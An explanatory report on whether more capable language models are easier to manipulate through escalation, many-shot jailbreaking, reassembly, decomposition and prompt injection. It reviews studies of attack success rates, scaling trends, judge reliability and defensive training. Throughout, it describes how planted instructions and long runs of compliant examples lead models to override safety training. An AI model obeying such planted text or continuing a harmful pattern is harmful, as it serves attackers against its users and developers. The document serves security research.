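# Do more capable AI models become easier to manipulate over many steps?

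## What the claim says and how it can be tested

### Models, refusals and contexts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual stages of building one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of websites, books and computer code. Developers then train it on instructions, so that it does what a user asks instead of just continuing the text. Model size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Capability is how well the model performs on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and task completion. The two are related, but a recent small model can outscore an old large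 one.

Before release, developers also put the model through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to do what its safety training should prevent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

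The context window is the amount of text a model can use at once, including the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task or pattern from examples in that text, with no change to its parameters. For example, if a user types ten city names, each followed by its airport code, and then an eleventh city, the model will usually reply with the eleventh code, even though the user never explained the task.

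Four kinds of attack work by many small steps:

- An escalation attack is a conversation that starts harmlessly and moves by small steps towards a harmful request.
- Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern.
- A reassembly attack scatters the parts of a harmful request through one context and leaves the target model to put them together.
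- A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into separate harmless-looking requests, whose answers the attacker combines.

These attacks rely on abilities that also make a model useful. Escalation requires a model that keeps track of a conversation, many-shot jailbreaking requires in-context learning, and reassembly requires a model that can find and combine scattered information. In a decomposition attack, the information is combined outside the target model, which only has to answer ordinary questions well.

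### The claim

The claim is that the attacks succeed more often as these abilities improve. This can mean two things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. The causal version is that the attacks would work better if a developer improved a model's capability and left its safety training unchanged. The product version is that among models as companies release them, with whatever safety training each has had, the stronger ones are easier to manipulate than the weaker ones. If a company increased its safety training with every release, the causal version could be true and the product version false.

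Researchers usually use the attack success rate to measure how easily a model can be manipulated. This is the share of harmful goals an attack achieves within a stated number of attempts, with a stated judge deciding what counts as success.

### Understanding and refusing

A many-step attack can fail because the model loses the thread, misses the pattern or cannot put the pieces together. It can also fail because the model follows it perfectly well and refuses. Let u be the chance that the model understands the attack and can carry it out, and let r be the chance that it refuses, given that it understands. Then

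success = u × (1 − r).

The formula holds exactly, without assuming that understanding and refusing are independent, because r counts refusals only among the cases where the model understands. *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) derives an expression of this form for jailbreaks that use images. It has a separate third factor, the chance that a model that understands and does not refuse delivers what the attacker wanted. Here, u includes that factor.

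Take three invented models:

| Model | u | r | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.40 | 42% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.80 | 19% |

Between the small and the medium model, u grows by a factor of 3.5, while the share of attacks not refused, (1 − r), falls only from 0.7 to 0.6, so success triples. Between the medium and the large model, u has little room left to grow and (1 − r) falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so success falls by more than half. Success rises with capability as long as u grows by a larger factor than (1 − r) shrinks. But u cannot exceed 1, so once a model understands nearly every attack, any further change in success has to come from refusal.

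The rise in r in the table is an assumption and does not follow from the formula. A model that understands an attack well enough to carry it out may also recognize it as an attack, but whether it then refuses depends on how its developers trained it.

The small model has the weakest refusals of the three, but it looks safe because it is too incompetent for the attack to work often, which gives it the lowest success rate. If an attacker found a simpler form of the attack that raised the model's u to 0.95 and left r unchanged, the success rate would rise from 14% to about 67%.

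Real tests show a similar pattern. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test of prompt injection, found more capable models easier to attack, an example of inverse scaling, in which results get worse as models get larger. It explained that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a study of malicious instructions hidden in the descriptions of software tools, some smaller models "failed safely" because they could not follow the attack's several steps. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) comes close to isolating u. In its tests of AI agents acting in the physical world, no model refused anything, so r was zero, and the remaining failed attacks are most naturally read as cases where the agent did not manage the task. The attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high.

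An older experiment gives numbers for both terms. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tried 30 methods on 32 harmful prompts and labelled every answer by hand as compliant, refusing or unclear. One method wrote the request in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear answer to 91% of these requests, refused 6% and complied with 3%. GPT-4 gave no unclear answers, refused 66% and complied with 34%. If "unclear" stands for not understanding, u went from 0.09 to 1, while r stayed at about two thirds. On that reading the whole elevenfold rise in success came from comprehension. (The value of r for GPT-3.5 Turbo rests on three prompts, so it is rough.)

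The same two models also show the opposite effect. A role-play prompt popular at the time worked on 97% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. Both models understood the prompt easily (u was near 1), so GPT-4's lower rate came from its more frequent refusals.

### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues also offered two accounts of why safety training fails, and the field still uses their names for them.

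The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. In one experiment, GPT-4 complied with 25% of the harmful requests when the prompt included a list of rules about how to word the answer, and with none when the rules were inverted. So the attack worked because of the model's tendency to follow those particular instructions, not just because the prompt contained extra text.

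The other account is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it hasn't been trained to refuse. The main example was Base64, an encoding that GPT-4 had apparently learned in pretraining. GPT-4's safety training had probably contained few harmful requests written in Base64.

Only mismatched generalisation predicts that the problem grows with capability. Every new ability is one more area for safety training to cover, and Wei and colleagues expected the number of possible attacks to grow combinatorially. However, their claim that scale makes the problem worse assumes that developers do not extend safety training to match. Competing objectives predicts that the problem persists at any size, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do. For example, InstructGPT, the OpenAI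 method on which GPT-4 built, penalised a model for drifting from its pretrained version even during safety training. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may also be easier to manipulate, but that is a separate hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from both accounts, and tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually. The Base64 example is largely obsolete. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two Anthropic models using encodings, ciphers and other fixed disguises. These attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. Developers can evidently close this kind of gap once they know about it. Many-step attacks may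 be harder to train away, because an escalating conversation or a series of innocent questions has no odd format that marks it as an attack.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The claim that more capable models are easier to manipulate can be based on comparing model sizes within one family, successive releases, or models from different makers. In each comparison, the models differ in more than capability, most importantly in their safety training.

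Comparing sizes within a family comes closest to testing the causal version, because the models share a maker and usually much of their data and training method. But makers do not always apply the same safety training to every size, and the same training need not have the same effect at every size. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, ran eleven attacks, with one judge and at most 100 calls to the target, on two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Seven attacks succeeded more often on the larger Llama than on the smaller one and four succeeded less often, mostly by a few percentage points. All eleven succeeded less often on the larger gpt-oss, with one falling from 58.0% to 22.5%. These attacks disguise or rewrite a single request and are not among the four many-step kinds, but the results show that the relation between size and attack success can differ between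 families. Safety training is a likely explanation, though the experiment did not vary it.

Successive releases usually differ in data, size and safety training, among other things. Shayegani and colleagues discuss an early case in which GPT-4 resisted a set of 78 known jailbreak prompts much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4 was more robust in general or had been trained on those prompts. Resistance also doesn't rise or fall steadily from one release to the next. Across two kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, Franco measured success rates of 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1. The attacking model changed before the last of these runs, which makes the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 harder to interpret. Fable 5's rate was also low partly because it returned an empty answer to 44% of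 the attempts. Among attempts that did get an answer, the stronger of the two attacks succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%).

Models from different makers differ in all these ways and more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three models and found Vicuna the most vulnerable under every judge they tried. They declined to say why, because the models differed in design, training and settings, and nobody had changed these one at a time. A ranking of makers can also depend heavily on which attacks go into the average. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models with one judge, and success against GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5% but ranged from 0% to 94% across attacks. *When the Manual Lies* reports that the most capable models are often the most vulnerable, but it compares models from different makers, so its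 results cannot separate the effect of capability from that of a company's approach to safety.

A cleaner test would change only one thing, such as the amount of safety training given to a single pretrained model or the reasoning effort of a single finished model. It would also use the same attacking model throughout, because the difference in general capability between attacker and target (the capability gap) may matter more than the target's capability alone.

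### What a success rate counts

Attack success rates normally count goals, not tries. A researcher takes a list of harmful requests, allows some number of attempts at each, and counts a request as a success if any attempt works. More attempts therefore mean a higher rate, even if the attack is no better. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

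1 − (1 − p)^K.

At 5% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is 72%. Allowing many attempts can also hide differences between models. Suppose each attempt on a second model has a 20% chance of success. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99% for both models, so a study that allowed that many would find them about equally weak.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but only 46% of the requests succeed at least once in 25 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation, and the share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks much more slowly than the simple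 formula implies.

Published comparisons have gone wrong on this point. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study had used the best of 392 answers per request for its own method but only one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent requests with no jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random, and got a success rate of 83%.

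Judges, which may be people, lists of refusal phrases or other language models, cause at least as much trouble. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It scored 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. A phrase-matching judge in effect leaves u out of the formula, so it can score a muddled model as dangerous. Language models also disagree with each other as judges. Of the same 6,840 suspected jailbreaks in Franco's study, the strictest of five judges confirmed 20.0% and the most lenient 66.5%.

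Giving every model the same judge does not fully solve the problem, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Its errors are more often false alarms on one system and missed successes on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This could easily happen when comparing strong and weak models, since their answers differ in length, fluency and relevance.

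In conversations, the turn limit also matters, because an attacker who may send twenty messages has more chances than one who may send five. So does whether the attacker restarts a failed conversation or continues it. Stopping rules differ too. Some studies stop at the first success, while others finish a fixed number of attempts and pick the best answer. Some require a completed harmful task, while others accept one harmful reply. In He and colleagues' tests, one attack succeeded more often than another after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%) but less often after a hundred (91.5% to 96.0%). In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies differ in their harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

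## Following instructions, including planted ones

Every many-step attack relies on the model following instructions in its input. Prompt injection is the simplest way to study this tendency on its own. The attacker plants a single instruction, which is harmless in most tests, so training to refuse harmful requests has little effect on the result.

### Following instructions and knowing whose to follow

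A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any document the user wants help with as one stream of text, separated only by markers. Suppose a user asks for a recipe for the dish named in a note, and the note reads "omelette" and then asks about the origins of yoga. A weak model may be unable to do either task. A stronger model can do both, so it also has to recognise that the question in the note does not come from the user and should not be answered. This ability is separate from following instructions, and training that improves instruction-following may not improve it.

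The omelette example comes from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, a study of how to train models against prompt injection. They also asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite each of 804 instructions more concisely. It rewrote only 19.8% correctly. After training to ignore instructions in its source material, it rewrote 78.9% correctly. A model of this size can certainly shorten a sentence, so it probably scored low at first because it treated the sentences as instructions to follow.

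A model's internal activations carry information about whether a command is an instruction to carry out or text to work on. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from these activations. Given one case of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly about 92% of the time for both a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Llama model, even when the formatting suggested the wrong answer. In a separate test, the same Qwen model still obeyed nearly half of the planted instructions, so a model can apparently encode where an instruction comes from and still follow it.

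### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The idea that this problem grows with scale goes back to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). The organisers tested models trained with roughly 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations. They called a model "larger" if its training used more computation, whether from more parameters or more data.

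One of the winning tasks tested prompt injection with 1,000 examples. Each prompt contained an instruction to repeat or capitalise some sentences and not to follow any later instructions. Several worked examples followed, and then a sentence containing a command, such as a request to list the seven dwarfs. The right answer was to repeat or capitalise that sentence like the others.

The organisers did not count how often a model obeyed the command. They measured its loss on the correct answer,

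loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text. A model that is certain of the right answer has a loss of 0. If p falls from 10% to 1%, the loss rises from 2.3 to 4.6, although the model would usually have been wrong in both cases. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, the loss can therefore get worse just because a model becomes more confident in its mistake.

The smallest models had a high loss. Loss fell as training increased to about 10^21 operations, a hundredth of what the largest models in the contest had used, then rose in every series of models. According to the organisers, the smallest models could not do the copying, models trained with about 10^21 operations had learned the pattern from the examples and applied it to the last sentence too, and still larger models began to follow the command inside that sentence. At large scale, the models with the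 highest loss belonged to two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further to behave as users want. This fits the explanation, although the contest did not vary the ability to follow instructions independently of other differences between the models.

### Curves of performance and curves of vulnerability

Researchers at Google then repeated the contest's experiments with much larger models. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) write in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* that performance recovered at the largest sizes on most of the tasks that had shown inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a logic task that most earlier large models had failed, but did worse than every GPT-3 model on a task that asks for a new ending to a well-known phrase.

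Researchers call this recovery U-shaped scaling because performance falls and then recovers as models grow. If performance under attack follows the same pattern, vulnerability rises and then falls, and mid-sized models are the easiest to manipulate.

On the prompt injection task, performance improved with model size and then got worse. The smallest models did badly without obeying the planted command (u was low in the formula u × (1 − r)), so their poor performance does not mean they were highly vulnerable. Obedience probably started near zero and grew with size. The contest's data for this task end while performance is still getting worse, so the recovery on other tasks does not show that larger models became safe from prompt injection.

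Sun and Miceli-Barone tried a similar attack on translation, and found a different trend in almost every model family. They used 817 English questions and their German, French, Romanian and Russian versions, and put an instruction before each one to answer the question instead of translating it. They counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark. They tested six families, with models ranging from 61 million to 175 billion parameters.

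When translating from English into German or French, OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models resisted the planted line best at the second or third of four sizes, and much less well at 175 billion parameters. Two later OpenAI models of that size reversed the decline, possibly because they were trained on computer code. Among the three sizes of Llama 2 chat models, the middle one was the most vulnerable. Google's T5 models showed no clear trend. The basic Llama 2 models got worse with size when the prompt contained no worked example, but adding one prevented this.

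The study also found an effect of ability separate from model size. Averaged over all models, 62.9% of attacked questions passed as translations from German into English, compared with 48.6% from English into German. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question distracts a model more when it is in the language the model knows best. Translating into English may also be easier, since a gap of similar size appeared without any attack (90.4% and 73.1%). The scoring was also crude, because a model passed if it only repeated the English question, as some Llama 2 models did.

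### Newer comparisons of planted instructions

Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, listed here from worst to best at following instructions, before adding any defence. Llama 3.3 70B followed planted instructions most often on every test in the comparison. It has as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, so size cannot explain the difference between those two. The comparison assumes that Meta trained all three models in similar ways, which Chen and colleagues could not control.

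They then trained each model to answer the user's request and ignore instructions in the accompanying data, and attack success fell for all three. On Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 99.7% to 4.0% on a test with 9,160 planted instructions, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. Llama 3.3 70B lost little of its ordinary ability. The defence was much weaker against an attack that tuned its wording using the model's internals. Training reduced that attack's success rate from 87.0% to 20.7% on the 8B model and from 98.1% to 47.1% on Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model was still easier to attack after training, although the training settings for the two differed somewhat.

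Whether larger models appear easier to manipulate depends on what the planted instruction asks for. On the test with 9,160 instructions, most of which take a sentence or two to answer, attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time against an undefended Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 98.9% against a newer one with 27 billion. The small model's rate was already so high that the larger one could hardly do worse. On AgentDojo, where the model has to operate software tools, the rates were 3.4% for the small model and 26.7% for the larger one. But the small model completed only 43.3% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, against 89.7% for the larger one, so at least part of its lower attack rate came from its limited ability to carry out tasks.

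From OpenAI's GPT-4o to its later GPT-5, attack success fell from 20.4% to 0.2% on AgentDojo but rose from 37.4% to 52.6% on the general test. OpenAI may have concentrated its defences on tool use, where a planted instruction can do real damage. These commercial products may also include hidden filters, so the results are for complete systems, not just the models inside them.

### Rankings that rise steadily and rankings that don't

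Search systems can use a language model to sort documents by relevance, and an attacker can add a sentence to a document to move it to the top. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this attack in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. One orders the model to pick the document, and the other gives the model a new definition of relevance. The table shows how often each version made a model switch its choice between two documents. Each cell covers about 4,100 comparisons, with the planted text at the end of the document.

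| Model | Order to pick the document | New definition of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Google's Gemma-3 models become more vulnerable fairly steadily as they get larger, apart from a dip at 27B. The Qwen-3 models don't follow this pattern. Even the smallest almost always follows the direct order, and under the new definition the compliance rate falls from 75.3% to 3.3% as size increases, then climbs to nearly 100%.

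Poor ranking ability explains part of the Gemma result. With no attack, Gemma-3 1B's rankings scored 0.23 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, while a plain keyword search scored 0.51. A model that can hardly rank documents is also bad at following instructions about ranking them. The smallest Qwen model also ranked poorly (0.55), but it switched its choice nearly every time. It may have judged relevance so poorly that almost any added sentence could change its choice. A control that added a neutral sentence would show whether it was following the planted instruction.

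Yin and colleagues also measured how much the attacks damaged complete rankings. The average quality loss was greatest at 14B in the Qwen-3 series and at 12B in the Gemma-3 series, and slightly smaller in the largest models. Attacks on two Flan-T5 models from Google, with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, succeeded only about 3% of the time on average. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the models' design, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. But these models are also older and were trained differently, so the design may not be the only reason.

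### Peaks in the middle

Yu and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen-2.5 on 480 short prompts. Planted instructions succeeded 32.1% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters, 37.5% at 1.5 billion, 37.1% at 3 billion, 47.0% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. The general rise is plausible, but the drop from 7 billion to 14 billion is weak evidence of a peak, because a difference of 4.5 percentage points could easily be chance with so few prompts. They also had to store the 14B model's parameters at reduced precision to fit it on their hardware, which may have changed its behaviour. Planted instructions succeeded only 27.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, although it did as well as the 7B Qwen model on the same tasks without an attack. The gap between these two similar-sized models was larger than the gap between the smallest and the most vulnerable Qwen models.

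*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader view, although it tests single-prompt jailbreaks rather than planted instructions. The researchers optimised attacks separately for each open model. The success rate peaked at a middle size in three series: 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in Qwen3.5 and 12B in Gemma. Averaged over two versions of the attack, it rose from 46.8% to 51.2% and then 55.8% across three sizes of Vicuna, but fell from 57.8% to 40.0% between two sizes of 01.AI's Yi.

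The direction of a trend with model size, and the size at which attack success peaks, can depend on which model the attacker used for preparation. In a second test in the same study, Wu and colleagues optimised the attacks on Qwen2.5 14B and reused them on the other models. This time success fell with size in Vicuna, from 64.8% to 61.8% and 58.7%. Among the other Qwen2.5 models, the largest, at 32B, was the most vulnerable. The peak at 14B in the first test may have a similar cause, since the program that wrote the starting prompts was a modified Qwen2.5 14B. Wu and colleagues warn against inferring that vulnerability changes at a particular capacity.

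### Planted content that persists

In systems that use tools and keep records between steps, planted text can keep influencing the model long after the model first reads it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in such systems and checked whether they appeared in the model's later behaviour. Wang carried out 14,293 runs on 24 models and tested susceptibility on 20 of them, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

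All 20 models adopted some of the planted content, at rates from 20% to 100%. The smallest model, a Qwen model for coding, had the lowest rate, but Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 only 50%. Many of the models ran under different conditions, so Wang tested for a size effect only among the seven tested with the same procedure. Size accounted for a quarter of the variation between them (R² = 0.25, p = 0.256). With seven models, R² would have to exceed about 0.57 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Wang explicitly does not conclude that size makes no difference.

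Other factors made a large difference. With the same planting method, models adopted the content in 98.9% of security-analysis tasks, 36.7% of information-retrieval tasks and 27.8% of code-recommendation tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 100% in the main panel but 50% in a smaller comparison of defences. Some of the content was also in the system prompt, where developers put their own rules. Models are supposed to obey the system prompt, so adopting content planted there is not always a failure to recognise an outsider's instruction.

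How long planted content keeps its effect matters more for many-step attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, planted preferences and instructions still worked in all ten trials after ten turns of unrelated conversation. A planted persona's effect fell from nine trials in ten to one. From the start, the model rejected a false claim about a well-known fact, but two Qwen models kept accepting such claims through a longer, 20-turn test. An attacker who gets one instruction accepted may therefore not have to repeat it at later steps.

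### From one step to many

Single-step tests only partly predict how models respond to many-step manipulation. In these tests, stronger models without special defences often follow planted text more readily than weaker ones, and a long chain of steps can magnify a small difference. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that follows each step 90% of the time completes the chain 35% of the time, while a model that follows each step 98% of the time completes it 82% of the time. But if a stronger model is slightly more likely to refuse at each step, the same compounding makes a long attack fail more often, unless the attacker can retry failed steps.

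The results for defences carry over less well to escalation attacks. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to obey the user and ignore instructions in documents, but in an escalation attack the attacker is the user. Chen and colleagues state that their method does not protect against malicious users, so its success against planted instructions is no evidence that a model will resist a conversation that escalates.

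The tests also rarely include instructions that build on each other. AgentDojo's tasks can run over several turns, but in Chen and colleagues' tests only one turn contained planted text. They also tested repetition by placing between two and ten paraphrases of one instruction inside each of 11,000 news articles. These attacks succeeded 52.9% of the time against the undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0% of the time after defensive training. They did not test instructions that reinforce one another across several messages, which would be closer to a many-step attack.

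In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, a defence worked for one step but failed over several. To reduce the effect of planted instructions, they edited the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B at a single position in the text. When they made the edit in a late layer, attacks succeeded in 25% of one-step runs but in 84% of runs with three or more steps, about the same as the overall rate with no edit. Editing the activations across the whole tool output lowered the overall rate to 32%.

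## Learning from many examples in one long prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking gives a model a long dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another. The dialogue ends with the request that the attacker wants answered. The attack relies on the model to continue the pattern, rather than on a planted instruction.

The attack exploits ordinary in-context learning, so it is a good test of whether greater capability itself makes models easier to manipulate. Researchers can add examples to the prompt and measure how fast each model picks up the pattern.

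### The founding study

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The attack had only just become practical, because the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023 (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers used a model without safety training to write the examples, and sent up to 256 of them in a single prompt.

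They ran three kinds of test. One made harmful requests, for example about weapons or disinformation. Another asked yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. The third asked harmless questions and checked whether the model replied with insults, as the assistant in the examples did. All five models took the psychopathy test, and about 128 examples were enough to make each give the undesirable answer nearly every time. On the insult test, Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its replies after about 8 examples and in over 90% after 256.

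Harmful requests took more examples. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 complied.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, prompts with 128 examples succeeded against Claude 2.0 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best of the benchmark's earlier attacks.

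The examples had to be varied, but they did not have to match the final request. Claude 2.0 helped with deception after examples from every category except deception, but not after examples about discrimination alone. The varied examples apparently taught the model to comply in general, even on a topic they did not cover.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a simple formula:

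−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer after reading n examples, and E is the average over many questions. The left-hand side is the average of −ln p, the loss that the Inverse Scaling Prize also used. A lower loss means a more successful attack. C sets the height of the curve and, if K is zero, equals the loss after one example. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as the attacker adds examples. K is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below.

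With K = 0, the number of examples needed to reach a given loss is

n = (C / loss)^(1/α).

Halving the loss requires 2^(1/α) times as many examples, which is 32 times as many if α is 0.2 but only about 10 times as many if α is 0.3. For a one-word answer, halving the loss could mean raising the answer's probability from 1% to 10%. If safety training raises C by 10%, the attacker needs 1.1^(1/α) times as many examples to reach the same loss, which is about 61% more if α is 0.2 and 37% more if α is 0.3.

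A small difference in the exponent therefore greatly changes how many examples an attacker needs. If two models each give a harmful one-word answer a probability of 1% after a single example, raising this to 50% takes about 13,000 examples for a model with an α of 0.2 and about 550 for one with an α of 0.3. To make the second model require as many examples as the first, its developer would have to reduce the initial probability from 1% to about 0.0007%.

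The loss is closely related to the success rate on yes-or-no questions, but the two can diverge on longer answers. There, the loss measures the probability of one exact wording, and a model can comply in many other ways. On the insult test, Claude 2.0 was already insulting users in most of its replies after 32 examples, even though the loss was still on the order of 100, which corresponds to a near-zero probability.

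The same formula described how the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 learned six harmless tasks, including trivia and common-sense reasoning, from examples. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanism as useful in-context learning. If so, developers may find it hard to block the attack without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples. Anil and colleagues also showed that a power law can arise if a model simply averages the information it gets from each example, but they did not test whether real models do this.

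### Larger models had larger exponents

The researchers tested the effect of size by attacking several models from the Claude 2.0 family and fitting a power law to each. Larger models had larger exponents, and attacks on them needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of success. All the models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the causal version of the claim. The next experiments show that safety training mostly changes C, so differences in safety training between the models are unlikely to explain the differences in α.

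But the evidence is thin. The plot labels the models from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts, so readers cannot calculate how much α grows with each doubling in size. Anil and colleagues say that larger models learn faster "on many tasks", but the plot does not name the task it covers. They refer to an appendix for results on insults, but its plots by model size cover the psychopathy test, a test of truthfulness and a set of school mathematics problems. Anil and colleagues do not break down the success rates on seriously harmful requests by model size.

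The appendix also complicates the result. It uses an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, and fits a joint law for the number of examples, n, and the number of parameters, N:

loss = C₁(1 + n/n₀)^(−α₁) + C₂(1 + N/N₀)^(−α₂).

The first term depends only on the examples and the second only on the model's size, so the exponent for examples, α₁, is the same for every model. A larger model has a lower loss at every n, but it does not learn faster. This law fitted the truthfulness and mathematics tests well but failed on the psychopathy test. The link between size and the exponent is therefore not a general rule of in-context learning, although a larger model needs fewer examples to reach a given loss whether or not that link holds.

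### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues also tracked the power law during a model's ordinary safety training. C rose, so the attack needed more examples, but α did not fall. They then trained models specifically to give harmless replies to attacks with up to 10 examples, and tested them on attacks with up to 30. C rose again and α hardly changed, whether the models learned by imitating good replies or by reinforcement.

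Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation. They treat a model as if it were weighing up which kind of text it is reading, and updating its estimate with each example. In simplified form,

odds of the harmful pattern after n examples = starting odds × Rⁿ,

where R is how many times more likely a typical example is under the harmful pattern than under the safe one. Safety training can lower the starting odds a great deal. As long as R stays above 1, though, enough examples will always overcome them. When Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction and safety training, they found this pattern. The training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but had not stopped the model from learning it from examples.

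The two formulas predict different amounts of protection. Suppose training cuts the starting odds by a factor of 1,000 and each example raises them by 10%. Under Arora and colleagues' law, the attacker then needs about 72 more examples, however many the attack took before. Under the power law, a higher C multiplies the number of examples needed. Arora and colleagues fitted both laws to seven Llama and Gemma models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The average errors were nearly the same (0.163 for their law and 0.168 for the power law), and most differences between the laws they compared were not statistically significant.

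Under either law, a longer context window can undo the gains from safety training. Growth from 4,000 to 10 million tokens allows 2,500 times as many examples. With K = 0, C would have to rise about 4.8-fold at α = 0.2, or 10.5-fold at α = 0.3, to keep the loss from the longest possible attack unchanged. A developer could limit the window instead, but that would make the model less useful.

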